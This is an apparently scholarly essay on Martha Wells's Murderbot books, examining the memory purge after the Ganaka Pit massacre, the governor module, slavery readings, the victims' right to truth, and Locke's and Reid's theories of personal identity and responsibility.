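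Tlacey's ComfortUnit wanted to kill her while its governor module was working, which is good evidence that constructs can think freely. Murderbot says in "Compulsory" that its own module controlled 93 percent of its behaviour, but it still had opinions about its clients.

In *Home*, Mensah thinks about Murderbot and reflects that it must be hard not to be paranoid "when you remember all the times your paranoia was justified". A SecUnit that could not remember those times would have less reason to distrust its owner.

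Two of Murderbot's attempts to free other constructs, both described in *Rebel Cyborgs* (Menendez, 2022), also bear on this question. In *Exit Strategy*, Murderbot offers to hack the module of a CombatUnit, a construct built for war, during a fight between them. Murderbot struggles to think of a good argument for free will, and the CombatUnit keeps fighting. In *Network Effect*, Murderbot sends a file of its own memories, along with the code that disables the module, to a SecUnit called Three. Menendez thinks Three runs the code because the file shows it what life is like after liberation.

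Murderbot's memories seem to have mattered to Three, but they may not fully explain why it acted differently from the CombatUnit, since Three also had more time to think. Three presumably had bad experiences of its own and had stayed obedient, but it had no idea how a free SecUnit might live. An owner worried about rebellion might therefore have more to fear from what SecUnits tell each other than from what each of them remembers.

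The third step is weaker, because a purge leaves organic memory behind. In her draft for the documentary, Bharadwaj writes that all constructs are aware of what they are and what others have done to them. If she is right, purges have not removed their grievance. But she knows only one SecUnit well, and she is writing to persuade an audience.

Even if all four steps hold, they show only that a purge could be used for control. According to a BingeBooks essay, the company would gladly erase Murderbot's consciousness if it knew Murderbot thought for itself. That is a fair guess about the company's attitude, but erasing a mind goes much further than deleting the memory of one episode. Murderbot identifies the occasion for only one purge, which followed a massacre, and there is no sign that the company was responding to discontent.

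### How Murderbot hacked the new module

Murderbot hacked its governor module after the purge, which is evidence against the idea that a purge keeps a SecUnit obedient. It had the company's system specifications from a download, and it worked out the module's codes while it was "stuck in a cubicle with nothing to do". Either the company sent the specifications after the purge or the purge left them in place. Either way, Murderbot had the technical knowledge it needed, even though it had lost its record of the massacre.

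Murderbot's stated motive was fear of losing control again, not the resentment of an owner that the control argument depends on. It doesn't seem to have had an escape plan either. In a passage of *Network Effect* that Križková quotes, it recalls realising that it could do whatever it wanted, and then wondering what it wanted.

Murderbot went on working for the company for about four years after the hack. Staying doesn't mean it was content, since Menendez points out that constant monitoring made it impossible to leave on its own. Križková reads the hack as rebellion, but she also says that Murderbot did not want to fall victim to another malfunction and be blamed for it. These readings are compatible, because Murderbot had to take away the company's main means of controlling it in order to protect itself and its clients.

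The purge may even have made Murderbot more likely to hack its governor module. Murderbot suspected that the module had failed. With a fuller memory, it might have suspected the malware instead, and disabling the module might not protect a SecUnit from such malware.

Slocombe and Dennis find it strange that the new module did not treat its own removal as forbidden. They suggest that it may have allowed the hack because Murderbot meant to prevent harm, or may not have recognised what Murderbot was doing. They also note that the idea is circular, because a SecUnit needs some freedom of action to find and switch off the device that limits its freedom.

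These are weaknesses of the module, and the company made them worse by apparently never checking for a hack, so Murderbot's escape can't be blamed on the purge alone. Murderbot is also an unusual case, because a SecUnit that a purge had kept obedient would be unlikely to tell its story. Its hack proves that a purge can fail to keep a SecUnit under control, but how often this happens is unknown.

### SecUnits as slaves

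Many critics describe SecUnits as slaves. *Murderbot* (2022), an essay on the character as a portrayal of autism, calls them "lab-built slaves". Menendez argues that corporations in the series treat constructs the way corporate capitalism has always treated people it considers subhuman. Križková compares the constructs' position with human trafficking and wage slavery.

Eason writes that enslaved SecUnits make better financial sense than human guards, and that their owners control them by force, whereas corporations hold their human workers by economic means. Amritesh, a reviewer for Strange Horizons, calls the governor module "the architecture of subjugation made literal" and sees it as proof that a being can be sentient and still be property.

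These readings rest mainly on the module and on property law. Eason and Amritesh do not discuss the purge. Menendez mentions that Murderbot's memory was wiped after the massacre, and Križková says this is standard procedure after such incidents. Slocombe and Dennis quote Murderbot on purges, but they do so while analyzing the module.

Slocombe and Dennis end their paper by suggesting that a governor module might ensure ethical behaviour in real life, but in science fiction it might serve "to control and manipulate particular forms of behaviour". They connect this with their reading of Murderbot as an enslaved cyborg whose makers have programmed it psychologically and ideologically as well as technologically.

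The critics use the word "manipulate" for the governor module, but it arguably suits the purge better. The module makes disobedience painful, and a SecUnit knows that it is under threat. A purge removes memories that the SecUnit would use to make decisions, and it may not notice that they are missing. The critics offer no evidence that the company purges SecUnits in order to manipulate them.

The slavery reading doesn't depend on such a purpose, because slave owners also reason that a slave is "too expensive to destroy." Even if the company purged Murderbot only to protect an investment, it was still treating a person's memory as its property.

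### Who learns about the killings?

The purge conceals the killings at Ganaka Pit only if it takes that knowledge from someone who would otherwise have had it. The most obvious candidate is Murderbot, which still knew after the purge that it had killed clients but could not have told an investigator how the killing began.

A SecUnit's recordings can be important evidence. In *Artificial Condition*, the news channels show what Murderbot saw when it found the bodies of another survey team, DeltFall, whom GrayCris had murdered. In *Exit Strategy*, Murderbot counts its recording of GrayCris representatives admitting their guilt as part of the case against them. In the television series, Mensah's team goes to court to seize Murderbot as evidence, according to Theme Ontology.

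The company was on DeltFall's side in that dispute, and the recordings helped the company. After Ganaka Pit, the company deleted a comparable recording. Murderbot does not mention a copy, but if the company kept one, it could still find out what had happened, and the purge only kept the recording from everyone else.

The company doesn't seem to have told later clients about the massacre, and Mensah's team discovered it only in the middle of the contract. The company could have kept quiet about a SecUnit's history without a purge. Murderbot still told the team that it had killed people, but because of the purge it couldn't tell them about the sabotage.

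The public knew the death toll and the phrase "equipment failure", neither of which depended on Murderbot's memory. Menendez argues that the supposedly murderous nature of SecUnits served as a convenient scapegoat to cover up the sabotage. She describes the fear of SecUnits as self-reinforcing. Corporations build constructs to kill and also produce serials about murderous rogues, and the resulting fear makes it very hard for a free SecUnit to live without an owner.

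A SecUnit that has lost its memory of the sabotage can't correct that picture. But such fear both helps and hurts a company that rents out guards, because it makes the governor module look indispensable but puts off customers like Mensah, who did not want a SecUnit in the first place.

The truth about Ganaka Pit might have helped the company. A rival mine had caused the deaths, so the company could have blamed the rival and perhaps sued it, much as it later joined its clients against GrayCris. But it would have had to admit that an outsider could turn its SecUnits against the people they guarded. The company may have known the cause and decided that this admission would do more damage than the vague official record. Or it may never have looked for the cause, and so deleted evidence that could have cleared its product of the worst suspicion.

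### Wrongs done to the SecUnit

The purge might also hide wrongs done to Murderbot. The most serious one at Ganaka Pit was the hijacking by malware, and Murderbot's memory was probably the best evidence of how it experienced that. Without that evidence, Murderbot looked like a faulty guard or a murderer, and nobody had a reason to treat it as a victim.

The evidence that purges conceal other wrongs is weaker. In *Artificial Condition*, Murderbot lists torture by clients among its experiences, so no purge has kept that from it. The torture may have happened after the last purge, Murderbot may remember it only through its organic tissue, or the company may never have thought it worth deleting.

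The company may also have left Murderbot a record of the pain it had inflicted. Murderbot plays ART recordings of the module's punishment, which it must have made while a module could still punish it. Some or all of them may date from between the installation of the new module and the hack, but any older ones survived the purge.

The company would have had little reason to hide the abuse of SecUnits within the Corporation Rim, because the law there recognised no victim. A client who tortures a SecUnit has damaged rented equipment, and the company treats the damage as an accounting matter. The company knew that its SecUnits were injured. Murderbot says it has been shot so often that the company stopped keeping count, which implies that the company once did.

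The company openly sent Murderbot back to work, as renting out SecUnits was its ordinary business, but it did not disclose this unit's history. This wronged the clients, who took on a risk they knew nothing about, as well as Murderbot, which had to guard people without knowing whether it might kill them too.

Concealing a SecUnit's past matters more once someone is willing to hear its account. At the end of *Exit Strategy*, in a passage that Menendez quotes, Mensah tells Murderbot that a full account of its situation "in your own words" could help the campaign for constructs' citizenship in Preservation. The company purged Murderbot's memory years before anyone asked it to testify, but the purge still prevents it from giving a full account.

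### What the families of the dead lose

The families of the 57 people who died at Ganaka Pit have a strong claim to know what happened, and human rights law offers a way to describe what they have lost. *Updated Set of principles for the protection and promotion of human rights* (Orentlicher, 2005) is guidance written for the United Nations on combating impunity, the failure to hold people to account for serious abuses. It covers an inalienable right to the truth (Principle 2), a duty to preserve memory (Principle 3) and the victims' right to know (Principle 4).

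Orentlicher's commentary for the United Nations (2005) places Principles 2 to 18 under the right to know and Principles 19 to 30 under the right to justice. The right to know the truth is therefore separate, and it doesn't lapse if nobody stands trial. According to a resolution of the United Nations Commission on Human Rights, human rights bodies have recognised that victims' relatives also have this right, which covers what happened and who was responsible.

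By that standard, the official record of Ganaka Pit gives the families very little. It leaves out the sabotage, so they don't know whom to hold responsible.

The purge is only part of the reason the families don't know the cause. The vague official record and the unmarked site did more to keep it from them, since the mine's own recordings survived and were enough for Murderbot to work it out. But Murderbot's memory could have held things the mine's cameras missed, such as how a particular person died or what they said. A family might want to know that even more than which company was guilty.

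The principles do not fit the case exactly. They set out the obligations of states and concern grave abuses, such as massive or systematic violations of human rights, while the deaths at Ganaka Pit were the unintended result of sabotage in a region that corporations rule. The principles would probably give the families no enforceable legal claim against the company. They still apply quite well as a moral standard, since the company held evidence about the deaths of 57 people and destroyed it.

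### Repair, client data and distress

The purge may also have had a more ordinary purpose, such as repair. Malware had infected the SecUnits, and wiping an infected machine is a sensible precaution. The ComfortUnits tried to reset SecSystem to its factory settings for much the same reason.

But a wipe meant to remove malware should clear everything the malware might have affected, whereas Murderbot describes losing a particular episode. If the company had found the malware, it would also have known that "equipment failure" was a poor description of the cause. The company installed a new governor module, which suggests that it blamed the old one, as Murderbot did. In that case, it had no technical reason to delete the memory as well as replace the module.

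The company may have acted without any diagnosis. If Križková is right that it erases memories as standard procedure after such incidents, its staff may have just followed a checklist. Murderbot says that SecUnit purges are always partial, which suggests that they are a familiar practice, but the remark includes no rule about when they happen.

The company may also have wanted to protect client data. According to *Exit Strategy*, Murderbot collected all of its clients' feeds while under contract, so a SecUnit's memory could contain one client's secrets when the company sent it to the next. The company also mines its clients' data for anything it can sell, and Murderbot says that nobody is as paranoid as the company about protecting the data it "collects and/or ...".

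Data protection would be a good reason to purge a SecUnit after every contract, but the company doesn't seem to do that. In *All Systems Red*, Murderbot complains that its last few contracts were like being stuck in a serial whose whole cast it hated, so it must remember them. It may have found a way to avoid routine purges after it hacked its governor module. But it says it has been purged only "a few" times, which is low for a SecUnit that has spent its whole life on contracts. Data protection might explain some of those purges, and it may have been an added benefit of the one after the massacre.

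The company seems unlikely to have purged Murderbot's memory to spare it distress, because it showed little concern for its SecUnits' feelings in other ways. It put up with their anxiety and depression as side effects of the intelligence it needed. The motive isn't absurd, though, since Murderbot itself wishes it could delete its memory of the combat bot attack at Milu.

The company knows what trauma is, because it sells a treatment for it. In *Home*, Mensah's friends discuss the Retrieved Client Protocol, which supports clients who have survived events such as kidnapping. The company offered it to Mensah after her rescue, and she refused. Clients in the Corporation Rim have to pay for this help. No client would pay for a SecUnit to have it, and the company had no obvious reason to provide it for free.

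Distress could still cost the company money if it made a SecUnit work badly. Murderbot measures its performance as a percentage, and in *Artificial Condition* the tension of walking among humans without armour brings it down to 96 percent. A guard with a vivid memory of killing its clients might do much worse, or hesitate when it had to use its weapons. On this view, the company purged Murderbot to make it productive again. This motive fits Murderbot's remark about expense better than kindness does, although Murderbot does not say the company thought this way.

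### Did the company mean to conceal the massacre?

The company might purge a SecUnit to conceal what it remembers, or it might have another purpose and destroy that information as a side effect. The families of the dead lose the same evidence either way, but the company has set out to deceive them only in the first case.

The best evidence of the company's intent is what it deleted. By Murderbot's account, the company removed Murderbot's memory of the massacre but left much else, including technical specifications that were far more dangerous for a SecUnit to have, unless Murderbot got those after the purge. This doesn't establish the motive, because the company would have deleted the same memory whether it wanted to hide an embarrassing event or to have a guard without disturbing memories.

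Other facts suggest that the company was not trying very hard to hide the killings. Murderbot still knew that it had killed its clients, and the death toll stayed in the public record. The recordings in the mine also survived, although they may have belonged to the mine's operator and been out of the company's reach. A character in *All Systems Red* describes the company in general as "more likely to kill you by accident".

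Carelessness is the most likely explanation. The company wanted its SecUnit back at work, and deleting the memory was a quick way to deal with anything in it that might cause trouble. It may not have considered what the families, or Murderbot, could have learned from the memory. Carelessness is less sinister than a cover-up, but it does not excuse the company. A duty to preserve memory, such as the one in Orentlicher's third principle, would mean little if it applied only to people who destroy evidence on purpose.

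## How does the missing memory shape what Murderbot believes about itself?

After the purge, Murderbot still knew that it had killed its clients, but it no longer knew why. On the first page of *All Systems Red*, it jokes that it "could have become a mass murderer" after hacking its governor module, but then it discovered the entertainment channels. "Compulsory" opens with a similar joke that Murderbot has thought about killing the humans but can always do that after the next series ends. Slocombe and Dennis note that both openings link a hacked module with killing people, as if murder were what a free SecUnit would naturally do.

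Later in the novella, Murderbot tells Mensah's team that it lost control, killed its clients and then hacked its new module "so that it wouldn't happen again". This account conflicts with the joke, in which the hack leaves Murderbot free to kill. Murderbot doesn't comment on the conflict, and the memory that might have resolved it is gone.

### The name

The publisher's summary of *Artificial Condition* says the massacre caused the SecUnit to "christen itself" Murderbot. Slocombe and Dennis give the same origin and think the name is partly a wry joke, since Murderbot spends much of its time saving lives. In Paste's *Let My Machine Talk to Me*, David Dark instead attributes the name to SecUnits being designed to kill quickly and efficiently, and calls it a "sobering self-assessment".

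Murderbot often uses "murderbot" for SecUnits in general, which gives Dark some support. Križková quotes its remark that murderbots aren't allowed to ride with the humans, and its description of how they fight. A SecUnit that had never harmed a client would still be a murderbot in this sense. But a word for the whole type is an odd personal name unless it also refers to something about the individual, and the massacre is the obvious candidate.

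The name is also harsher than the story Murderbot tells Mensah's team. Murder implies intent, but a guard that loses control of its systems kills people without meaning to. If Murderbot fully believed this account, it would have less reason to call itself a murderer. The name fits better with a suspicion it doesn't mention to the team, that it meant to kill them.

Murderbot never intended anyone to hear its name. When Gurathin, an augmented human on Mensah's team, gets into its internal feed and announces the name to everyone present, Murderbot says, "That was private."

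### Two possibilities

At the start of *Artificial Condition*, Murderbot has left Mensah and has been wondering why it did so and what it wants. It says it will have a plan once it has the answer to "an important question", which it explains to ART during the journey.

Murderbot needs to know whether its governor module failed or whether it hacked the module to kill its clients. "Those are the only two possibilities," it says. They match the two impressions it gave in the first book, but it now treats the joke about becoming a mass murderer as a serious possibility.

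Murderbot told Mensah's team about hacking the module that the company installed after the killings. If it hacked a module in order to kill, that must have been the earlier one, and the company must have deleted its memory of doing so along with the rest. Murderbot has no evidence of an earlier hack, but after a purge it can't treat a missing memory as evidence that nothing happened.

### ART's questions

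ART first asks whether the incident happened at all. Murderbot has taken this for granted, and ART soon confirms it from the public record. The question is still sensible, because Murderbot's owner had edited its memory. It seems even more sensible after *System Collapse*, in which Murderbot has a vivid memory of something that never happened.

ART next asks whether Murderbot caused the incident or an outside influence used Murderbot to cause it. Neither of Murderbot's two possibilities includes an outside influence. In both, the governor module stops working, either by itself or because Murderbot broke it, and the killing follows. Murderbot assumes that a SecUnit kills its clients only when nothing restrains it. It hasn't considered that someone else could take control of it, although it described losing control of its systems and should have asked who or what gained it.

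ART asks who benefited from the massacre, if there was an outside influence. Murderbot has been treating the massacre as a fact about itself, while ART considers it as something that happened among competing companies. ART is nearly right, but the rival mine hoped to gain from a delay, not from the deaths.

Murderbot resists, saying it knows it *could* have hacked its module. It points to its head and adds that hacking the module is the reason it is there at all. Its answer shows only that it had the ability. ART asks in reply why the company never found the current hack, which makes Murderbot consider what its owner would have done if Murderbot's worst suspicion were true.

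### How much of this comes from the purge?

The purge left Murderbot without the facts, but it doesn't fully explain why Murderbot looked for the cause in its own module. Murderbot explains itself in a similar way even when its memory is intact.

When Murderbot can't explain something it did, it tends to blame a component. In "Compulsory", it remembers rescuing the miner but doesn't know why it did so, and suggests that suddenly getting free will does "weird things to your impulse control". In *Rogue Protocol*, it says that one of its reactions is written into the DNA of its organic parts. Slocombe and Dennis, who cite this passage, think it is misreading a conditioned response.

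The company's behaviour encouraged the same conclusion. It replaced Murderbot's governor module after the massacre, which gave Murderbot good reason to think the old one was faulty. Murderbot had also absorbed the popular view of SecUnits. When ART first frightens it, Murderbot is a rogue SecUnit lying low and watching a serial. It still reflects that rogue SecUnits aren't known for lying low and avoiding trouble, and that in ART's place it wouldn't have trusted itself either.

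The purge left a gap, which Murderbot filled with what it already believed about SecUnits and itself. A full memory of the massacre might not have corrected those beliefs, because it would have included the killing but perhaps not the malware, which Murderbot could not recognise while infected. But Murderbot might also have remembered that the other SecUnits and the bots went out of control at the same time, which would have made it seem much less likely that it had decided on its own to kill.

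### After the discovery

Murderbot hoped that visiting the site would bring its memory back. It found the mine's records instead, so it has learned what caused the massacre but does not remember the event, much as a person might learn about an accident from their early childhood.

ART calls the discovery good news because Murderbot wasn't at fault, but Murderbot mostly feels "awful". SuperSummary's guide to the novella says this is because an accidental massacre confirms that the universe has no purpose and that humans are greedy. The guide also suggests that Murderbot may envy SecUnits still under human control, because they have a clear purpose and no doubts. The second idea is hard to reconcile with the later books. In *Network Effect*, Murderbot says that self-determination isn't always a joy but that it beats the alternative "by a lot".

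A scene in Wells's *System Collapse* (2023) suggests a simpler explanation. The colonists of a remote planet have hurt one another under the influence of alien contamination that can take over minds. Karime, the chief negotiator in ART's crew, says that the colonists know what caused this but will need time to come to terms with it. Murderbot says it understands "the whole idea of not forgiving stuff that happens to you". It doesn't mention Ganaka Pit, but it is in a similar position, because it knows that something from outside made it kill and it still has to live with having done so.

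After learning about the malware, Murderbot no longer has to wonder whether it chose to kill its clients. Slocombe and Dennis point out that it still insists it hacked its governor module, and they think it claims agency through the hack. Murderbot had no working mind during the massacre, but it carried out the hack itself and can now be sure that the hack was not part of a plan to kill anyone.

Murderbot still uses its name after the discovery. In the third chapter of *System Collapse*, when it catches itself standing around uselessly, it thinks, "Get it together, Murderbot." It also repeats its old joke. Križková quotes a line from *Rogue Protocol*, the book after the discovery, in which it again calls itself a heartless killing machine and then adds that this was sarcasm.

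Murderbot can keep its name because the name never depended on the massacre alone. In *Fugitive Telemetry*, Murderbot describes itself as having been "a killing machine for whichever humans rented me". In *System Collapse*, it reminds Mensah's colleague Ratthi that it has guns in its arms, and says that this is the whole point of it. Like Dark's explanation of the name, these remarks are about what its makers built it for, which the truth about Ganaka Pit doesn't change.

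It is less clear whether Murderbot still feels guilty. Križková thinks it investigated out of remorse and dread that its own decision had caused the deaths, and she concludes that the discovery proves it innocent. But "awful" could mean guilt, grief for the people it killed, or horror at how little the sabotage was meant to achieve. Murderbot is more specific about what it owes the four ComfortUnits, and it acts on that debt when it frees a fifth.

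Murderbot still fears losing control in *Network Effect*, where it says that it was a thing before it was a person and could be a thing again if it isn't careful. Learning about the malware gave it more reason to fear this. It had hacked its governor module to protect itself, but now it knew that the danger could come from something other than the module.

### The mind it wants to keep

Murderbot works hard to find out about its past, but it doesn't want to become what it was then. When it realises that ART could strip its memory, it wants "to keep me the way I was", meaning with the mind it has had to itself since the hack.

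The two wishes are compatible because Murderbot wants different things from the two periods. The deleted memory matters to it as evidence of whether it was at fault at Ganaka Pit. SuperSummary's guide suggests that if it was, it might malfunction and kill again, which fits the reason Murderbot gave Mensah's team for the hack. Losing its memories since then would be a different kind of loss from not knowing what happened at the mine, because they include its serials, its habits and the people it has come to care about.

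This also suggests that a second purge would erase Murderbot's memory of the period in which it has made its own choices, whereas the company's first purge erased its memory of something it did while it was not in control of itself.

### A diary for other people

The books are Murderbot's version of that period. Križková argues that they are closer to a memoir than a diary because they have no dated entries. She also notes that Murderbot begins its story with Mensah's team, although it had been free for about 35,000 hours before it met them, and she finds no clear reason for the choice.

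Križková thinks Murderbot expects readers. It explains things it wouldn't need to tell itself, such as how SecUnits fight, and answers reactions it imagines readers having ("I know, I was surprised, too"). It also writes in a human language, although it talks to its closest friend in a data exchange language that humans can't read without an interpreter. She even suggests that the books could be a transcript of Bharadwaj's documentary, but admits that nothing in them indicates this.

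She considers Murderbot's account accurate because the SecUnit can draw on recorded data. That is a good argument for its time with Mensah's team, but not for the massacre, because the company deleted that data and Murderbot had to reconstruct the event from other records. She also warns that any first-person narrator is fallible and that a diary doesn't give readers direct access to the facts.

Križková calls the diary an act of defiance. Murderbot could not have written it without the hack, and she thinks it could persuade humans and constructs that SecUnits are persons. Once other people have a copy, another purge could not erase Murderbot's story, although Murderbot doesn't mention this advantage.

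Murderbot doesn't tell its readers everything. Križková's main example of censorship is that it never names the company. She thinks Murderbot expects readers and doesn't want to risk exposing the company. She says Murderbot uses the diary to sort out its feelings, but often reports only that it is having an emotion, without saying which one.

### The redacted event

In *System Collapse*, Murderbot leaves out something much larger. In the opening chapter, set on the contaminated planet, Murderbot says that the tall plants around it are making it nervous, and that at least the reason is connected with survival "instead of... redacted". It had decided with ART, Mensah and two of ART's crew that it wouldn't return to the planet, "because of redacted".

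The word "redacted" keeps appearing where an explanation should be. Sometimes it replaces the end of a sentence, and once it stands alone between two paragraphs. According to Cannonball Read (2024), readers can tell that something is badly wrong with Murderbot, but Murderbot has redacted it from the diaries.

According to SuperSummary's study guide to *System Collapse*, a false memory appeared spontaneously in Murderbot's archive shortly before the novel starts. The memory came from the contaminated site where infected colonists had held Murderbot during *Network Effect*. Murderbot's performance dropped so fast that it shut down involuntarily in front of the whole crew. The humans decided it had had a flashback. Mensah suggested that its organic brain tissue was reacting as a traumatised human's would, which nobody had studied in a construct.

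The colonists had put Murderbot in an excavation under the site to contaminate it. It got away, but it had come close to another Ganaka Pit, where something from outside took over its mind. In the second chapter, Murderbot mentions an alien virus that takes over brains and adds, "Because that had happened. Almost happened." The correction may show how hard it is for Murderbot to keep the false memory separate from the real event.

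The flashback also damages Murderbot's confidence in its own records. After the purge, it could consider its data reliable but incomplete and blame its brain tissue for vague, irritating images. Now the archive contains something false too. Murderbot has little respect for the tissue, which it says "did one thing right for once" when it helped Murderbot rebuild its memory.

The effects continue through the mission. Murderbot is afraid of shutting down again while people depend on it, puts off decisions, and stands still when it should be working. Križková compares its symptoms to post-traumatic stress disorder, though nobody in the novel uses the term. Murderbot tells nearly everyone that it is fine, but admits to readers that pretending to be fine for Mensah was hard. It also admits that it is angry with another SecUnit because anger is easier than facing what is upsetting it. ART, whose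 medical system is certified in trauma recovery, remarks that anger is "safer".

### Deleting a memory and refusing to discuss it

The company's purge and Murderbot's redaction both leave a gap in the story of its life. The purge hid the truth from Murderbot itself, while the redaction hides it only from readers, since Murderbot remembers the event and the crew saw it happen.

Murderbot also marks its omissions with the word "redacted," so a reader knows roughly where something is missing. Murderbot knew about the purge after Ganaka Pit, but it had no similar markers to show which parts of the story were missing, so it believed there were only two possibilities.

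Because of the redaction, readers see the consequences of an event without knowing its cause, much as Murderbot did earlier. When Tor published the third chapter in advance, one reader commented that it sounded like self-censorship and wondered whether Murderbot had been suicidal. The guess was reasonable given the fragments, but it made the familiar mistake of treating an involuntary reaction as Murderbot's decision.

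Murderbot can reverse its omission, and gradually does. It also can't quite bring itself to delete anything. In the second chapter, it starts to imagine walking away from the others across the planet, then breaks off and says it is going to tag the section for deletion, but the section is still there. The company purged Murderbot's memory of Ganaka Pit without giving it that choice.

The redaction is still harmful, because Murderbot's silence doesn't stop its symptoms and makes them harder for other people to help with. ART has been through a traumatic experience too, and Iris, one of its crew, says it will "verbally act out" until it has processed what happened. ART's outbursts alarm anyone within range of its weapons, but they let the crew know what it is thinking, whereas Murderbot says it doesn't want to talk about its own experience.

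Still, Murderbot has a right to keep silent about its past, whereas the company never had a right to purge its memory. A person may decide whether and when to describe the worst thing that has happened to them. Mensah accepts this when Murderbot can't face four private messages from worried friends. It asks her to tell them it is fine, and she agrees, adding that she will say it "just" needs a little space.

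### Emotion checks

According to SuperSummary, Murderbot acknowledges by the end of *System Collapse* that it needs trauma recovery. The guide stresses that the novel treats trauma as a lasting condition to manage with other people's support. The next book, *Platform Decay* (2026), supports this reading by giving Murderbot a mental health module, which Winter Is Coming connects with the traumatic events of *System Collapse*.

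The blog review *Platform Decay, by Martha Wells* says that Murderbot installed the module reluctantly and that it monitors the organic neural tissue. That tissue is the part of Murderbot's mind that the company's purges could not reach and that Mensah thought had produced the flashback. Before it had the module to watch for trouble, Murderbot learned what was going on there when an image or a feeling took it by surprise.

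The module regularly asks Murderbot how it is feeling, and Murderbot includes its answers in the narration. Open Letters Review's *Platform Decay by Martha Wells* quotes one that begins "Emotion check: Angry" and notes that the checks come at the most inconvenient moments. *Platform Decay / Martha Wells* (2026), another blog review, says that Murderbot is also trying to be more honest with itself and its clients. In the previous book, it would probably have written "redacted" instead. Murderbot chose this module for itself, unlike the governor module, which punished it even for sulking.

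## Is Murderbot responsible for killings it cannot remember?

Murderbot's doubt about Ganaka Pit combines three questions, which are whether its body killed the clients, whether it was in control of that body, and whether anyone can hold it responsible for something it can't remember. The purge makes these hard to tell apart because it erased most of Murderbot's own evidence on all of them. The answers can differ. A sleepwalker who breaks a window and a murderer who forgets his crime in old age both did something they can't remember, but only the murderer was in control when he did it.

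### Did its body do the killing?

Slocombe and Dennis have no doubt that Murderbot "did kill humans during the incident". Murderbot says the same, and the mine's records fit.

A body can be involved in violence without committing it. Slocombe and Dennis make this point about the film *Ex Machina*, in which a robot called Ava whispers to another robot, Kyoko, whose knife later wounds their maker, Nathan. Several critics write that Kyoko stabs him, but Slocombe and Dennis argue that Nathan steps backwards onto the blade, and that Ava need only have told Kyoko to stand in the corridor and hold up the knife. They think Kyoko is probably not sentient and is simply Ava's tool.

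The infected SecUnits did much more than stand in a corridor, so it is accurate to say that Murderbot's body killed people. But while Ava arranged the scene for her own purpose, nobody aimed the SecUnits at their victims. The saboteurs wanted to stop some hauler bots, so Murderbot was not even a murderer's weapon.

### Was it in control?

Murder also requires a guilty mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*. The MIT Press Reader's *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, an essay about the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, introduces the idea with an accident at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, where a malfunctioning robotic arm pushed a repairman against a milling machine, which crushed him. The essay suggests that a Philadelphia newspaper reported the death because the public imagined that a robot might have evil intentions. An industrial arm has no intentions, but Murderbot normally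 does, so it makes sense to ask whether it had a guilty mind when it killed.

Slocombe and Dennis conclude that Murderbot "lacks culpability in terms of controlling its own actions" because the malware had left it no mind to act with.

The conclusion is sound even if Murderbot's mind was present during the killings. Murderbot told Mensah's team that it lost control of its systems, which could have happened while it was aware but unable to intervene. The images in its brain tissue suggest that some part of it was registering events, unless the images come from the aftermath.

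Slocombe and Dennis distinguish between conceiving of an action, desiring it and performing it. They apply this distinction only to the governor module, but it is also useful for understanding the malware's effects. If the malware controlled only Murderbot's actions, Murderbot may have watched its body kill people it had no wish to hurt. If the malware also changed its desires, Murderbot wanted to kill them for as long as the infection lasted. It would not be to blame in either case, because even the wish would have come from someone else's code, but remembering that wish would be much harder to live with.

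Murderbot thought the answer depended on whether it had hacked its governor module before the killings, but the order matters less than it supposed. Even if it had already hacked the module, just to watch serials, the malware could still have reached it through SecSystem, as it reached the other SecUnits, whose modules evidently didn't stop them from killing. Murderbot would then be at fault only if the hack itself was reckless, as drinking before driving is. The module exists to enforce obedience rather than to protect people, so disabling it would not have been reckless in that way.

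If Murderbot had hacked the module in order to kill, and had then carried out the plan, it would be a murderer. However, the plan would have to cause the deaths. In *The Purity of Agent-Regret*, the philosopher Jake Wojtowicz imagines a driver who has often wished someone dead and then runs that person over by accident. The driver's hatred doesn't make the accident murder. Likewise, a SecUnit planning to kill its clients would not have murdered them if malware had taken over its body first.

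### Locke on forgotten acts

If Murderbot had been in control, though, it would be less obvious whether anyone could hold it to account after the purge. The English philosopher John Locke, in *An essay concerning human understanding*, gives a reason to think nobody could.

In book II, chapter 27, Locke distinguishes a *man* from a *person*. A man is a living human body and remains the same man as long as that body lives. A person is "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and can think of itself as the same being at different times. A person extends only as far back as their consciousness does. A past action is mine if I can still be conscious of having done it, which in practice means that I remember doing it.

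Locke calls "person" a forensic, or legal, term for assigning actions, and the credit or blame for them, to beings that can follow a law and feel happiness and misery. Murderbot meets this definition, even if the official record calls SecUnits equipment. Its owner relied on these capacities when it used a governor module to control Murderbot. The module enforces rules by threatening pain, so it works only on a being that can understand a rule and suffer for breaking it.

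Locke thinks that someone who has forgotten an action and can never recover the memory is the same man who did it but not the same person. He says that punishing Socrates awake for what Socrates thought in his sleep would be no fairer than punishing one twin for what the other did. He argues that being punished for a deed one can have no consciousness of is no different from being created miserable. He adds that the law does not punish a sane man for what he did while mad. Murderbot could use both defences, since it was in effect mad during the massacre and has since lost most of its memory of the event.

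One objection is that courts punish people for what they do when drunk, even if they remember nothing afterwards. Locke replies that the courts have no choice, because witnesses can prove what the drunkard did, but he can't prove that he has really forgotten it. On Judgement Day, when God knows every heart, Locke expects that "no one shall be made to answer for what he knows nothing of".

A purge removes much of this difficulty. The company itself deleted the memory, so it could confirm that Murderbot was not pretending to have forgotten. If the deletion had been complete, a court following Locke's reasoning would have to release Murderbot even if it had deliberately killed all 57 people. That is hard to accept, because an owner could then clear its SecUnits of guilt with the same procedure that prepares them for their next contract.

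Locke's rule is hard to apply here because the deletion was incomplete. He asks whether a being can "repeat the idea of any past action" with the consciousness it originally had of it. An image of a body on the floor would not meet that standard, but an image of Murderbot's own arm firing might, if it came with the awareness of doing it. Murderbot doesn't describe its images closely enough for readers to tell. If only some of them qualified, it would be accountable only for the deaths its brain tissue happened to keep a memory of, which seems far too arbitrary a basis for guilt.

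Locke also considers the opposite error, in which a mind remembers doing something it never did. He can't rule this out, and since such a memory could bring punishment, he trusts the goodness of God to prevent it. Murderbot has no such guarantee, and in *System Collapse* its archive produces a vivid memory of an event that never happened. A false memory of a killing could convince Murderbot that it was guilty, and losing a true memory can leave it unable to tell whether it was.

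### Reid's objection

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), argues that Locke's theory contradicts itself. He imagines a boy flogged at school for robbing an orchard. The boy becomes an officer, captures an enemy flag in his first campaign, and becomes a general late in life. He still remembers the flogging when he captures the flag, but by the time he is a general he has forgotten the flogging and remembers capturing the flag.

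By Locke's rule, the general is the same person as the young officer, and the young officer is the same person as the boy. It follows that the general is the same person as the boy. But the general can't remember the flogging, so by the same rule he is not.

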